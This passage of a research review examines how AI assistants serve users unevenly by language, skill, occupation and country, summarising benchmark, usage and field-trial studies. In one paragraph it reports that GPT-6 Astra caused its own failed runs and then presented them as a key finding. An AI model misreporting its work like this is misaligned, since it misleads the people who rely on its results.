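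The results were more worrying for individuals. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but decisions still differed among those that passed an independent check. Most of this variation had little to do with the social group a style suggested, so complainants could lose money because of how they happened to word a complaint, even if they didn't belong to a group that loses on average.

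### Second-language English and typing errors

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied non-native English in a paper also called *Lost in Translation*. They started with requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, such as requests for help with a letter. A model translated each one into English at several levels of fluency, which ranged from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). The researchers gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. An AI judge, which was also given a good translation of the request, scored the replies from 1 to 5.

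Replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality for each extra level on one of these scales, and about 0.21 points higher when the model was ten times larger. If a writer is one level lower on two scales, and each difference lowers the score by 0.1 points, the total loss is about the same as from using a model a tenth of the size.

The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but they tended to match the writer's level of organisation and vocabulary. This matters if someone wants a letter that sounds more fluent than they do.

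Bad grammar itself may do little harm. When the researchers compared requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies, while better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better ones. A low content score means that the request is vague or poorly developed, so part of the measured effect comes from missing information rather than foreign-sounding English. The AI judge's scores also agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55), and the translations may not resemble what Chinese speakers write in English.

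*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gave clinicians and models the same medical cases with changes to the patient's gender, the style of language or the format. Where the clinical content stayed the same, gender and style changed the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'. An anxious or slangy message can therefore affect a model's advice more than it would affect a doctor's.

These experiments leave out several common ways of using an assistant, such as mixing two languages in one message, typing Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, and speaking instead of typing. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, for example, removed mixed-language messages from their data. Shani and colleagues pointed out that spelling a language in a second script gives a model fewer examples of each form of a word. Quality may well fall as a result. With speech, software may mishear the question before the model receives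 it. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that speech recognition works better for some varieties of English than for others. The figures for typed English don't measure these losses.

### Skill and habit

People also get less from an assistant when they don't know what to ask. *It was never the keyboard* (Lokshin, 2026), an essay by a World Bank economist, argues that knowing a subject now matters much more than knowing how to write prompts, because current models can usually work out what a clumsy request means. In its example, a novice asks whether there are dinosaurs on Jupiter, learns that there are not, and doesn't know what to ask next. A planetary scientist asks how well a telescope can detect methane on distant planets, and each answer suggests another question. The answers may be equally accurate, but the scientist gains far more from them.

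Lokshin cites a trial in Kenya in which an AI adviser helped stronger business owners and hurt weaker ones, but also acknowledges that less skilled workers gain most on structured tasks such as customer service. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent model, completed far fewer tasks when users only hinted at what they wanted, so the claim that phrasing hardly matters any more is too strong.

Evidence that experts get better results is often hard to interpret. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), prior knowledge and university ranking were the most consistent background predictors of students' exam scores in AI-assisted courses on Python and game theory. But students who knew more or attended higher-ranked universities would probably have scored higher without AI too. Anthropic's finding that long-standing users of Claude succeed more often has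 a similar problem, because those users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

We can separate a model's failure from a user's unfamiliarity by asking what a competent person would have done with the same message. An indirect request that contains all the necessary details should get the same result as a direct one, so a worse result is the model's fault. If a tenant asks about an eviction without naming the city, a good lawyer would ask where the tenant lives before answering. An assistant that guesses instead can give a wrong answer because the tenant didn't know that the law depends on the city. If the tenant gets a correct and clear answer but doesn't know what to do next, a more accurate answer wouldn't help.

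### Adapting an answer without weakening it

Some variation in how answers are worded is desirable, because a child and a doctor need different explanations of the same thing. But the correct option on a SciQ question is the same whoever asks it, so the 25-point difference in Claude 3 Opus's accuracy between more and less educated Iranians isn't helpful adaptation.

For open questions, Yousefi and colleagues propose a *factual floor*, a set of core facts that every user should get when they are relevant, while the wording, tone and examples can vary. They included this floor in short instructions for the six models. Excluding a question about pregnancy, for which medical guidance differs, Claude Sonnet's average rose from 3.7 facts to 5.1 and GPT-5.5's from 4.9 to 6.1. Grok's fell from 6.1 to 5.5 as its answers became much shorter.

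The right content can also depend on the user. Without the instructions, GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22 per cent of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88 per cent of its answers to 40-year-olds. American guidelines recommend these medicines for adults but not for teenagers, so a doctor would advise the two differently. The doctor could still mention the medicines to a 16-year-old and explain why they are not the first choice at that age. With the instructions, GPT-5.5 named them in 83 per cent of its answers to teenagers, but the program that counted the mentions could not distinguish a recommendation from a warning.

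It is harder to say whether experts lose anything when a model skips the basics, since a lung specialist may not want to hear that nicotine patches exist. When an invented lung specialist who smoked asked Claude Sonnet how to quit, one reply covered only two of the seven kinds of fact and dwelt on the shame that health workers feel about smoking. Claude's answers to experts were no shorter than its answers to novices, so it was not just giving experts the same facts in fewer words. A real specialist could at least notice what was missing and ask for it, but a person with little schooling may be unable to tell that an answer about science is wrong.

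## How does quality vary across sectors and kinds of work?

An assistant that writes an excellent marketing plan may be little help to a roofer in Seattle, even when the conversation is in perfect English. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls a model jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from people's. By this definition, a model that did worse than people by the same margin at everything would be smooth.

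They propose measuring jaggedness by first scoring the model against people on each task:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of z across tasks, with z capped, for example at 3, so that one superhuman ability does not dominate the result. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on competition maths and −1.02 on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method, and the result depends heavily on which tasks are included. The index also doesn't show whether a particular person will run into a model's weak spots.

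### Why a good average can mislead

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models what happens when an organisation chooses an AI system by its benchmark score. The benchmark may give some kinds of task much more or less weight than they have in the organisation's own work. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
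| Emails | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Spreadsheets | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Local permit applications | 40% | 10% | 70% |

The benchmark reports an error rate of 10.5 per cent (0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 40). The user meets errors 30.5 per cent of the time (0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 40). If e is the error rate on a task, b its share of the benchmark and u its share of the user's work, then

user's error rate − benchmark's error rate = sum over all tasks of (u − b) × e

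A user's error rate is higher than the benchmark's when the user does more of the tasks that the system handles worst, but it can also be lower. Someone whose work is 80 per cent emails, 15 per cent spreadsheets and 5 per cent permits would meet errors only 7.5 per cent of the time, so the benchmark overstates that person's error rate.

The mismatch also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Halving the errors in emails and spreadsheets would lower the benchmark's error rate by 3.25 percentage points but the permit-heavy user's by only 1.25. Cutting permit errors from 40 to 30 per cent would lower the benchmark's rate by 1 point and the user's by 7. Gans argues that providers should report performance by task category so that buyers can apply their own weights. The categories would have to be narrow, because an average for "legal work" could hide poor results on land law.

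In an earlier paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) reached a similar conclusion for users whose mix of tasks isn't unusual. In the model, the AI has the answers at scattered points and estimates those in between, least accurately in the middle of wide gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80 per cent of the crossing on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). In the same way, a task picked at random is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one.

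Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80 per cent of the time on the longer ones. A better model can similarly make fewer mistakes overall and remain just as uneven. This version assumes that an evaluator averages over gaps. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the proportions users bring them would avoid the problem, so the mismatch between task mixes described in the later paper is more relevant to differences between sectors.

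In both models, knowing where the system fails is valuable. The user in the table could stop using it for permits and keep it for the rest, which would avoid most of the errors. But it would then help with only 30 per cent of the work.

### Which jobs the tests cover

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of professional work, with 1,320 tasks collected from professionals who average 14 years' experience. It covers the nine sectors that each supply more than 5 per cent of US GDP and, within each sector, the roughly five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60 per cent of its tasks as digital, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

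Each of these steps shifts the test towards work typical of the training population. The GDP threshold excludes farming, a small part of the American economy but a major employer in much of Africa. The digital rule excludes roofers and cooks. Scores for retail trade therefore reflect the sector's desk work, not stocking shelves or running a market stall. Government tasks can also be specific to the United States. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one in which an official answers a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, a pension scheme for US federal employees. A model's success on this task is weak evidence that it could help a land registry in Kano.

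GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Its instructions contain all the context a model needs, and when the researchers cut them to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

Experts from each occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. In 2025, the strongest models came close to matching the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. Those models are now old and the order of the sectors may have changed, but the study's estimate of when a model saves time is still useful. A professional took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If professionals try the model once and redo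 the task whenever the result isn't good enough, then

expected time = model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

where w is the chance that the result is good enough. Since the model itself takes only a few minutes, it saves time only if w is above about 28 per cent. By this estimate GPT-5, with a w of 39 per cent, would make professionals 1.12 times as fast, while GPT-4o, with 12.5 per cent, would slow them to 0.87 times their normal speed. An assistant can therefore save time in one sector and waste it in another. The estimate is harsh, because it counts a result as good enough only if graders preferred it to the professional's, and much of the work they rejected was still usable.

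Newer tests mostly add office jobs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager, but reports results only for the original GDPval tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* cover investment banking, corporate law, consulting, accounting, medicine and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) used simulated office software to test agents on 657 tasks in finance, personnel, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. Claude Fable 5 did best, completing 48.6 per cent of the objectives without breaking a business rule.

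None of these tests covers farming or manual trades. Their coverage of law and government is too narrow to show how well an assistant would serve a small-town solicitor or a district council.

### Falling short near the centre

High scores on a public test may not carry over to similar work. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests for AI, extended GDPval with tasks it has not published. The table gives Mercor's scores for five models.

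| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's extension | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

Fable 5 ranked last of the five models on the public tasks and first on the unpublished ones. Developers may have tuned some models on the public tasks or on close imitations of them. But the unpublished tasks may also be harder, which would lower every score even if no model had been tuned.

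Fable 5 did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that judges rated its work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index came out. One model can thus score 79, 65, 49 or 16 per cent on tests of professional work, depending on the tasks and on what counts as success.

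The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The staff are about as close to the models' training population as users get, since they write in English, analyse data and know the technology well. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work.

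The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 per cent of its runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. An employer who relied on that index alone could therefore expect too much of the leading models.

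Epoch tested only a few tasks from one workplace, and its own staff set the standard. It also drops tasks that models have mastered, so the scores understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Once Fable 5.1 could make acceptable basic charts, Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. A draft that meets 65 per cent of the requirements may also save time, though someone has to find and fix its faults.

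The newest models' remaining weaknesses may be harder to notice than plain mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the website it made, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but had not identified any of them itself. This is one experienced user's impression. If it holds more generally, people who know a field well will get much more from such a model than people who can't tell what is missing.

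### What people use assistants for

Records of use cover many jobs that the tests leave out. In *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) matched the work-related part of nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products in April 2026 to a standard American list of occupations and their tasks. They counted a task as one people use AI for if at least 25 users worldwide did it in the sample. In the median occupation with any such task, 21 per cent of tasks met this threshold. At least three-quarters of tasks met it in 3 per cent of occupations, including human resources specialists and software testers, while none met it in 29 per cent, including fast-food cooks, refuse collectors and police patrol officers.

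These figures depend partly on how common an occupation is. Suppose one worker in a thousand appears in the sample using AI for a task. An occupation with 100,000 workers would supply 100 users and pass the threshold, while one with 10,000 would supply 10 and fall short. The data also omit business customers' paid use of Gemini through their own software. About 30 per cent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, compared with 36 and 49 per cent in two Anthropic studies. Iscenko and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their own stricter privacy rules.

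Low use is weak evidence of low quality. A cook might get excellent answers about food safety but have no free hand to type with. Other workers may never have tried an assistant, may have an employer who bans them, or may get faster answers from a colleague. An assistant could also be very good at something a worker needs only twice a year. ATLAS records what people asked about but not whether the answers helped.

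Heavy use of AI for a task is weak evidence that it does the task well. Outside work, government services and civic obligations made up almost 20 times as large a share of AI interactions as they did of Americans' time. People may turn to an assistant because government offices are hard to deal with, even if its answers are mediocre.

Manual workers do have questions for an AI assistant. More than 10,000 conversations in the sample concerned car mechanics' work, such as testing components, rewiring and inspecting parts for wear. These conversations were more than twice as likely as the average work conversation to involve images or other media. Industrial machinery mechanics used Gemini to interpret test results and error messages. In manual tasks, people overwhelmingly asked the AI for information or instruction rather than to do the job.

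### Three causes of weak results

A sector can get poor results because its tasks don't suit a text-based assistant, because developers have put little effort into training for it, or because the assistant lacks local tools or data. To tell these causes apart, we can imagine an experienced professional on the phone who has only the information the assistant has.

Suppose the Seattle roofer asks the assistant why a chimney leaks. If a professional would have to climb up and press on the boards to find out, the task doesn't suit a text conversation, and a model that knew more about roofing would not help much. A photograph might help, which may be why mechanics send so many. If a professional could find the cause from the roofer's description but the assistant can't, the problem is probably its training. If a professional would first need the building's plans or the local code, the assistant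 is missing data.

Developers have commercial reasons to train models more for some kinds of work than others. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares about 1.7 million American software engineers, whose median pay is $133,000, with about 350,000 people in writing jobs at around $70,000. On those figures, total pay in software is roughly nine times as large. Programs are also easier to check automatically than essays. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional documents, coding and computer use, though a launch page is stronger evidence of what a company wants to sell than of what it trained on.

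Progress has been fast in the professions that attract this attention. The top score on Mercor's test of agents in banking, law and consulting was 24 per cent in January 2026, according to BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*, and has since reached 75.5 per cent. Mercor revised the test in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. General improvements in models could also explain much of the rise. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would need to track successive models on two kinds of desk work that are equally suited to text, where developers train for only one of them.

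A model can have all the knowledge a task requires and still fail because its tools are missing or awkward. In the same February article, Epoch AI describes asking agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. Claude struggled to copy the text at all, and OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Agents have improved since then, but a small shop or a district council may use software that no AI developer has tested, or keep its records on paper.

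The causes often occur together. Roofers write down little of what they know, partly because much of it is physical, which leaves developers less text to train on. When the maize trader in Kano asks whether to sell today, the assistant may lack both this morning's prices and any training in how local traders judge a harvest. Supplying the prices would solve only part of the problem.

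## Do people far from the centre gain less from AI in practice?

An AI assistant can be worth more to one user than to another even if it gives that user worse answers, as with the deposit letters in Seattle and Kano. In another invented example, two farmers are trying to work out what is killing their crops. The farmer in Iowa can call an agronomist at the state university and finds the right cause 70 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent with an AI assistant. The farmer near Kano has nobody to ask and is right 30 per cent of the time. The assistant knows less about West African pests, so it raises this farmer's accuracy only to 70 per cent. That is still a gain of 40 percentage points, compared with 20 for the farmer in Iowa.

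For any two users, one far from the centre and one near it,

far user's gain − near user's gain = gap without the assistant − gap with it

The assistant narrows the gap between the farmers from 40 points to 20, so the farmer near Kano gains 20 points more than the one in Iowa. The farmer near Kano would gain less only if their accuracy with the assistant fell below 50 per cent.

This calculation treats every point as equally valuable, which is reasonable for correct diagnoses but not for everything. If a bank rejects loan applications that score below 80 out of 100, an applicant whose score rises from 30 to 70 gains nothing, while one whose score rises from 70 to 90 gets the loan.

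Few studies measure what people far from the centre achieve with and without an AI assistant. There is much more evidence on whether people use AI, in which language and for what, and some researchers use that evidence to estimate the gains.

### The languages people choose

People tend to avoid using an assistant in languages it handles badly. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, between April and September 2024. Daepp and Slaughter sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations.

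For each country, they compared the share of users who mainly wrote in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. The share writing in English was generally the smaller of the two in Europe and the Americas but the larger in Asia, Oceania and Africa, so English was over-represented in those last three regions.

They also compared each language's usage with models' average score in that language on MMLU-ProX, the exam in 29 languages. Most languages with scores below about 65 appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, including Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Above 65, usage was higher and generally rose with the score. African languages were almost absent.

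| Region | Languages tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Americas and Europe | 12 | 64.6 |
| Asia and Oceania | 12 | 58.1 |
| Africa | 5 | 41.3 |

Daepp and Slaughter warn that their study is descriptive and can't show that poor performance caused people to choose English. Other explanations are plausible. Regular chatbot users in 2024 were probably better educated than their neighbours, and so more likely to know English. Many African schools also teach in English, so students' homework questions may already be in English. The scores are averages over 15 models, not results for Copilot itself, and 65 is only roughly where a fitted curve begins to rise.

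The data are also old, and Daepp and Slaughter call for new research on how use has changed. The best models now score nearly as well in Yoruba as in English on translated exams. If poor quality did hold people back, some languages like Yoruba should have become more common in conversations with assistants since the data were collected.

If people switch to English to get better answers, the language gap affects them less than test scores suggest. A Hausa speaker who writes good English can avoid most of that gap, but not the gap in the assistant's knowledge of Nigeria. People who know only Hausa can't switch, and some may give up on assistants, so a sample of regular users would miss them.

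People in richer and poorer countries also used Copilot for different purposes. Schoolwork was the most common main purpose in two-thirds of countries, and was more common in poorer ones (its correlation with GDP per capita was −0.64). Leisure was more common in richer countries (0.69). Studies of the early internet had found the reverse, with disadvantaged people using it more for entertainment and less for learning. Daepp and Slaughter suggest that students may adopt AI first in poorer countries, that people elsewhere may do their paid work in other chatbots, or that needs may really differ. How much people gain from help with schoolwork depends on whether they learn from it or only copy the answers, which the records don't show.

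### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 in each country used a generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts data from its own software for the mix of devices, internet access and population. The table's second-quarter figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September update, and the rest come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The "Global North" is roughly the world's rich countries and the "Global South" the rest.

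| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | South as share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

The gap that Microsoft describes as widening has grown in percentage points, but the South's rate of use has stayed at about 56 or 57 per cent of the North's throughout. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South in relative terms, by 5.2 per cent against 4.7 per cent in the North.

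Much of the gap comes from internet access. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. As a rough calculation, dividing AI use in the first quarter by internet access gives about 31 AI users per 100 internet users in the North and 23 in the South, which puts the South's rate at 77 per cent of the North's. Differences in electricity supply, income, digital skills and language could all contribute to the rest of the gap.

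Being close to the centre doesn't guarantee high use either. American users probably get some of the best answers in the world, but 33.0 per cent of working-age Americans used these products in the second quarter of 2026, which ranked the country 21st. The share was 64.3 per cent in Singapore and close to 50 per cent in France.

Microsoft believes AI use is growing rapidly in Asia partly because models have improved in Asian languages. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43 per cent in South Korea, 36 per cent in Thailand and 34 per cent in Japan. On the MMLU exam, the gap between English and Japanese narrowed from 20 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o. On a harder version of the exam, GPT-5 scored higher in Japanese than in English.

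The timing only partly fits this explanation. GPT-4o's Japanese result dates from August 2024, well before most of the growth. Microsoft also credits smartphones, support for images and new national policies. It has a commercial interest in linking better models to higher use. A stronger test would compare growth in use between languages where a new model improved a lot and those where it improved little. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using model releases as natural experiments of this kind.

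### How much of the adoption gap comes from language

Language appears to reduce AI adoption, but by much less than the raw gap between countries. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, classified 147 countries and economies by how much online text exists in their dominant language. In 2025, 9.9 per cent of working-age people used AI in countries where low-resource languages predominate, compared with 21.3 per cent elsewhere.

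Countries whose dominant language has little online text also tend to be poorer. After adjusting for GDP per capita, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, Misra and colleagues estimated that adoption in these countries would have been 12.1 per cent instead of 10.0 per cent if the dominant language had more online text. This difference of 2.1 points is less than a fifth of the unadjusted gap of 11.4 points.

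Adoption in this result was 17 per cent below prediction (2.1 / 12.1). The 20 per cent figure that people often quote is the shortfall as a share of observed adoption (2.1 / 10.0 = 21 per cent).

The estimate is also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 21 per cent figure runs from 4 to 38 per cent. Misra and colleagues tried four statistical methods, which gave shortfalls of between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but for two of the methods the interval just included zero. Few countries with better-resourced languages closely resemble the poor countries with low-resource languages, so after weighting, the comparison rests on the equivalent of only about 21 countries.

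Assigning one language to a whole country also produces inconsistencies. The list classes Benin and Chad as high-resource countries and Côte d'Ivoire as a low-resource one, although French is an official language in all three. Random mistakes of this kind would usually make the estimated effect too small, and alternative classifications gave similar or larger effects. However, the analysis did not adjust for literacy or schooling. If these are lower in countries with low-resource languages, even at the same income, some of the 2.1 points may not be due to the quality of AI.

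Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the shortfall between 2024 and 2025. Their data end too early to show whether the latest models' progress in smaller languages has raised adoption.

Low adoption in a country, like low use in an occupation, is weak evidence that people would gain little from AI. The people who do adopt it there may be those who gain most, and then their average gain would overstate what everyone else would get.

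### Gains inferred from usage

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper published by the International Monetary Fund, put a money value on the time AI saves. They used the Anthropic Economic Index, whose recent editions sample a million Claude conversations each and match them to occupational tasks. The value of the time saved is roughly

value = number of conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

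added up over tasks and countries, and scaled up from Claude to all AI assistants. For February 2026, this gave $2.7 trillion a year for 86 countries, or 3.4 per cent of their combined GDP. Different assumptions about Claude's usage and market share put the total anywhere from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

Fan and Nguyen estimate that the gains from AI were worth 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income ones. They inferred these values from usage and did not measure what anyone achieved.

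For each task, they use a single worldwide estimate of hours saved, which Claude itself produced. Changing existing software counts as saving 3.24 hours and answering a customer's question 0.29 hours, regardless of who asks or how good the answer is. Good advice about a Seattle tenancy and wrong advice about one in Kano would therefore count as saving the same time if they fell under the same task. The method can show that poor countries use AI less, and for different tasks, but not whether their users gain less each time.

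#### Concentration within countries

Fan and Nguyen also measured whether the saved hours go mainly to well-paid occupations. They ranked nine groups of occupations by pay in each country and calculated

concentration index = (2 / μ) × sum over groups of g × (R − ½) × e

where g is a group's share of the hours saved, e is its share of workers and R is its position on the wage ladder, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. μ is the sum of g × e over all groups. The index is positive if the savings go mainly to well-paid groups and negative if they go mainly to badly paid ones.

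Suppose a country has equal numbers of food workers, office workers and programmers, listed from lowest to highest paid, and the groups receive 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the savings respectively. The index would be 0.4. In the real data it was 0.49 for the United States, 0.78 for Kenya, 0.84 for India and 0.98 for Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that nearly all the gains in many developing countries go to a small professional elite.

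Most of the difference between Tanzania and the United States could come from the size of their professional classes. If one group received all the time saved, the index would be 2 × (R − ½), where R is how far up the wage ladder the middle of that group sits. American professionals make up 23 per cent of workers, and the middle of the group is 77 per cent of the way up. If they received all the savings, the American index would be 0.53, only slightly above the actual 0.49. In a country where professionals are the best-paid 5 per cent of workers, the same pattern of use would give 0.95. Fewer than 5 per cent of Tanzanian workers are professionals. The index does show that AI use bypasses a larger share of workers in Tanzania, but much of this comes from the jobs people have rather than from how well AI serves them.

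Two features of the data may also push the index up in poor countries. Anthropic withholds a task from a country's figures if too few conversations there involve it, which removes rarer tasks in countries with little use. Of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, 20 showed no change because every remaining conversation fell into one occupational group.

The other problem is that the data record the task, not the user's job. Help with coursework falls under education, a professional occupation, so helping a Ugandan student with homework may count as saving a teacher's time. Schoolwork was an especially common use of Copilot in low-income countries. If the same is true of Claude, this misclassification could matter most where the index is highest.

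The concentration may be easing. Between November 2025 and February 2026 the index fell in 43 of the 81 countries, compared with 23 in the previous three months. It fell faster where English is an official language, but only by about 0.005 per period on a scale that runs up to 1. Fan and Nguyen suggest, without having tested it directly, that models contain more information about the laws, curricula and business documents of countries that write them in English, and so can help with a wider range of jobs. Having English as an official language made no significant difference to the size of the gains relative to GDP or to the level of the index.

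### What field trials have found

A randomised trial measures counterfactual value directly, because it compares people who get an assistant with similar people who don't. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports one in Sierra Leone, among the world's poorest countries. The trial covered 1,763 junior secondary students at 12 schools in Port Loko District, in 48 mathematics classes, 24 with Gemini and 24 without. For eight weeks, researchers asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons, 12 hours in total. The final data cover 1,637 students, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

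Students in the classes with Gemini, including those who had not used it as intended, scored on average 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics. That gain would move the median student in the comparison group to about the 60th percentile. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

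*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, equates the effect with more than a year of typical progress. Such conversions depend on how much students normally learn in a year. Where they learn little, even a modest gain can equal many months of school. An assistant might also be so useful there because students learn little without it.

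Stronger students in the trial gained the most, which suggests that an assistant can help a group far from the centre on average while widening the differences within it.

The result is weak evidence about people who use an assistant alone or in a local language. Teachers led the lessons, and English is the official language of Sierra Leone, although most people speak Krio, Temne or another language at home. School mathematics also requires little of the local knowledge that models lack. Google ran the trial on its own product, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

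In Otis and colleagues' Kenyan trial of an AI adviser, which Lokshin cites, stronger business owners also did better, while weaker ones did worse than they would have without it. Running a shop involves many open-ended decisions, and an owner has to judge which suggestions suit the business.

Trials in richer countries have often found the opposite. Fan and Nguyen describe one in which an AI assistant raised productivity at a customer-service call centre by an average of 15 per cent, and less experienced and less skilled agents gained most. In another, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and helped weaker writers most.

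The type of task may explain the difference better than the country does. A call-centre agent deals with similar problems all day, and the company knows what a good reply looks like, so an assistant can pass on what the best agents do. If so, novice call-centre agents in Nairobi and Ohio might gain equally from AI, and struggling shopkeepers in both places might do equally badly with an AI adviser, though none of these trials tested this.

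Their results also don't carry over easily to medicine or farming, where one confidently stated mistake about a drug dose or a pesticide can outweigh many small benefits. A trial in these fields would have to count serious harms separately from average gains.

### Does AI widen gaps or help most where expertise is scarce?

Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) argue in an OECD working paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, that AI will widen gaps between countries. They break a country's productivity gain into three parts: how much AI helps with a task, what share of the economy's tasks it can help with, and how many people and firms adopt it. Poor countries are at a disadvantage on the last two because they have more farming and less office work, their internet connections are worse, and AI tools cost more relative to income. ChatGPT use per person is about a tenth as high in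 low-income countries as in high-income ones. Young workforces and knowledge from abroad could help, but Chaar and colleagues think the disadvantages may well outweigh them. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions to the obstacles.

They find no clear evidence that the first part, the gain per task, differs between rich and poor countries. This part matters most for the opposing view that AI helps most where expertise is scarce.

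Both views can be right, because one is about countries and the other is about users. The table extends the example of the two farmers to two countries. Its rates of use are Microsoft's figures for the Global North and South in the second quarter of 2026, and the other figures are invented.

| | Country near the centre | Country far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per task for people who use AI (points) | 20 | 40 |
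| Share of work AI can help with | 40% | 20% |
| Share of people using AI | 28.8% | 16.2% |
| Average gain over all people and work (points) | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Each user in the far country gains twice as much per task as a user in the near country, but the far country as a whole gains little more than half as much. If the kind of work were the same in both countries, the far country would gain slightly more.

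There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI currently widens gaps between countries, but it mostly concerns access and the kinds of work people do. It doesn't show that people far from the centre gain less when they use an assistant. The best evidence on that point is the trial in Sierra Leone, where students gained substantially on average despite their distance from the centre.

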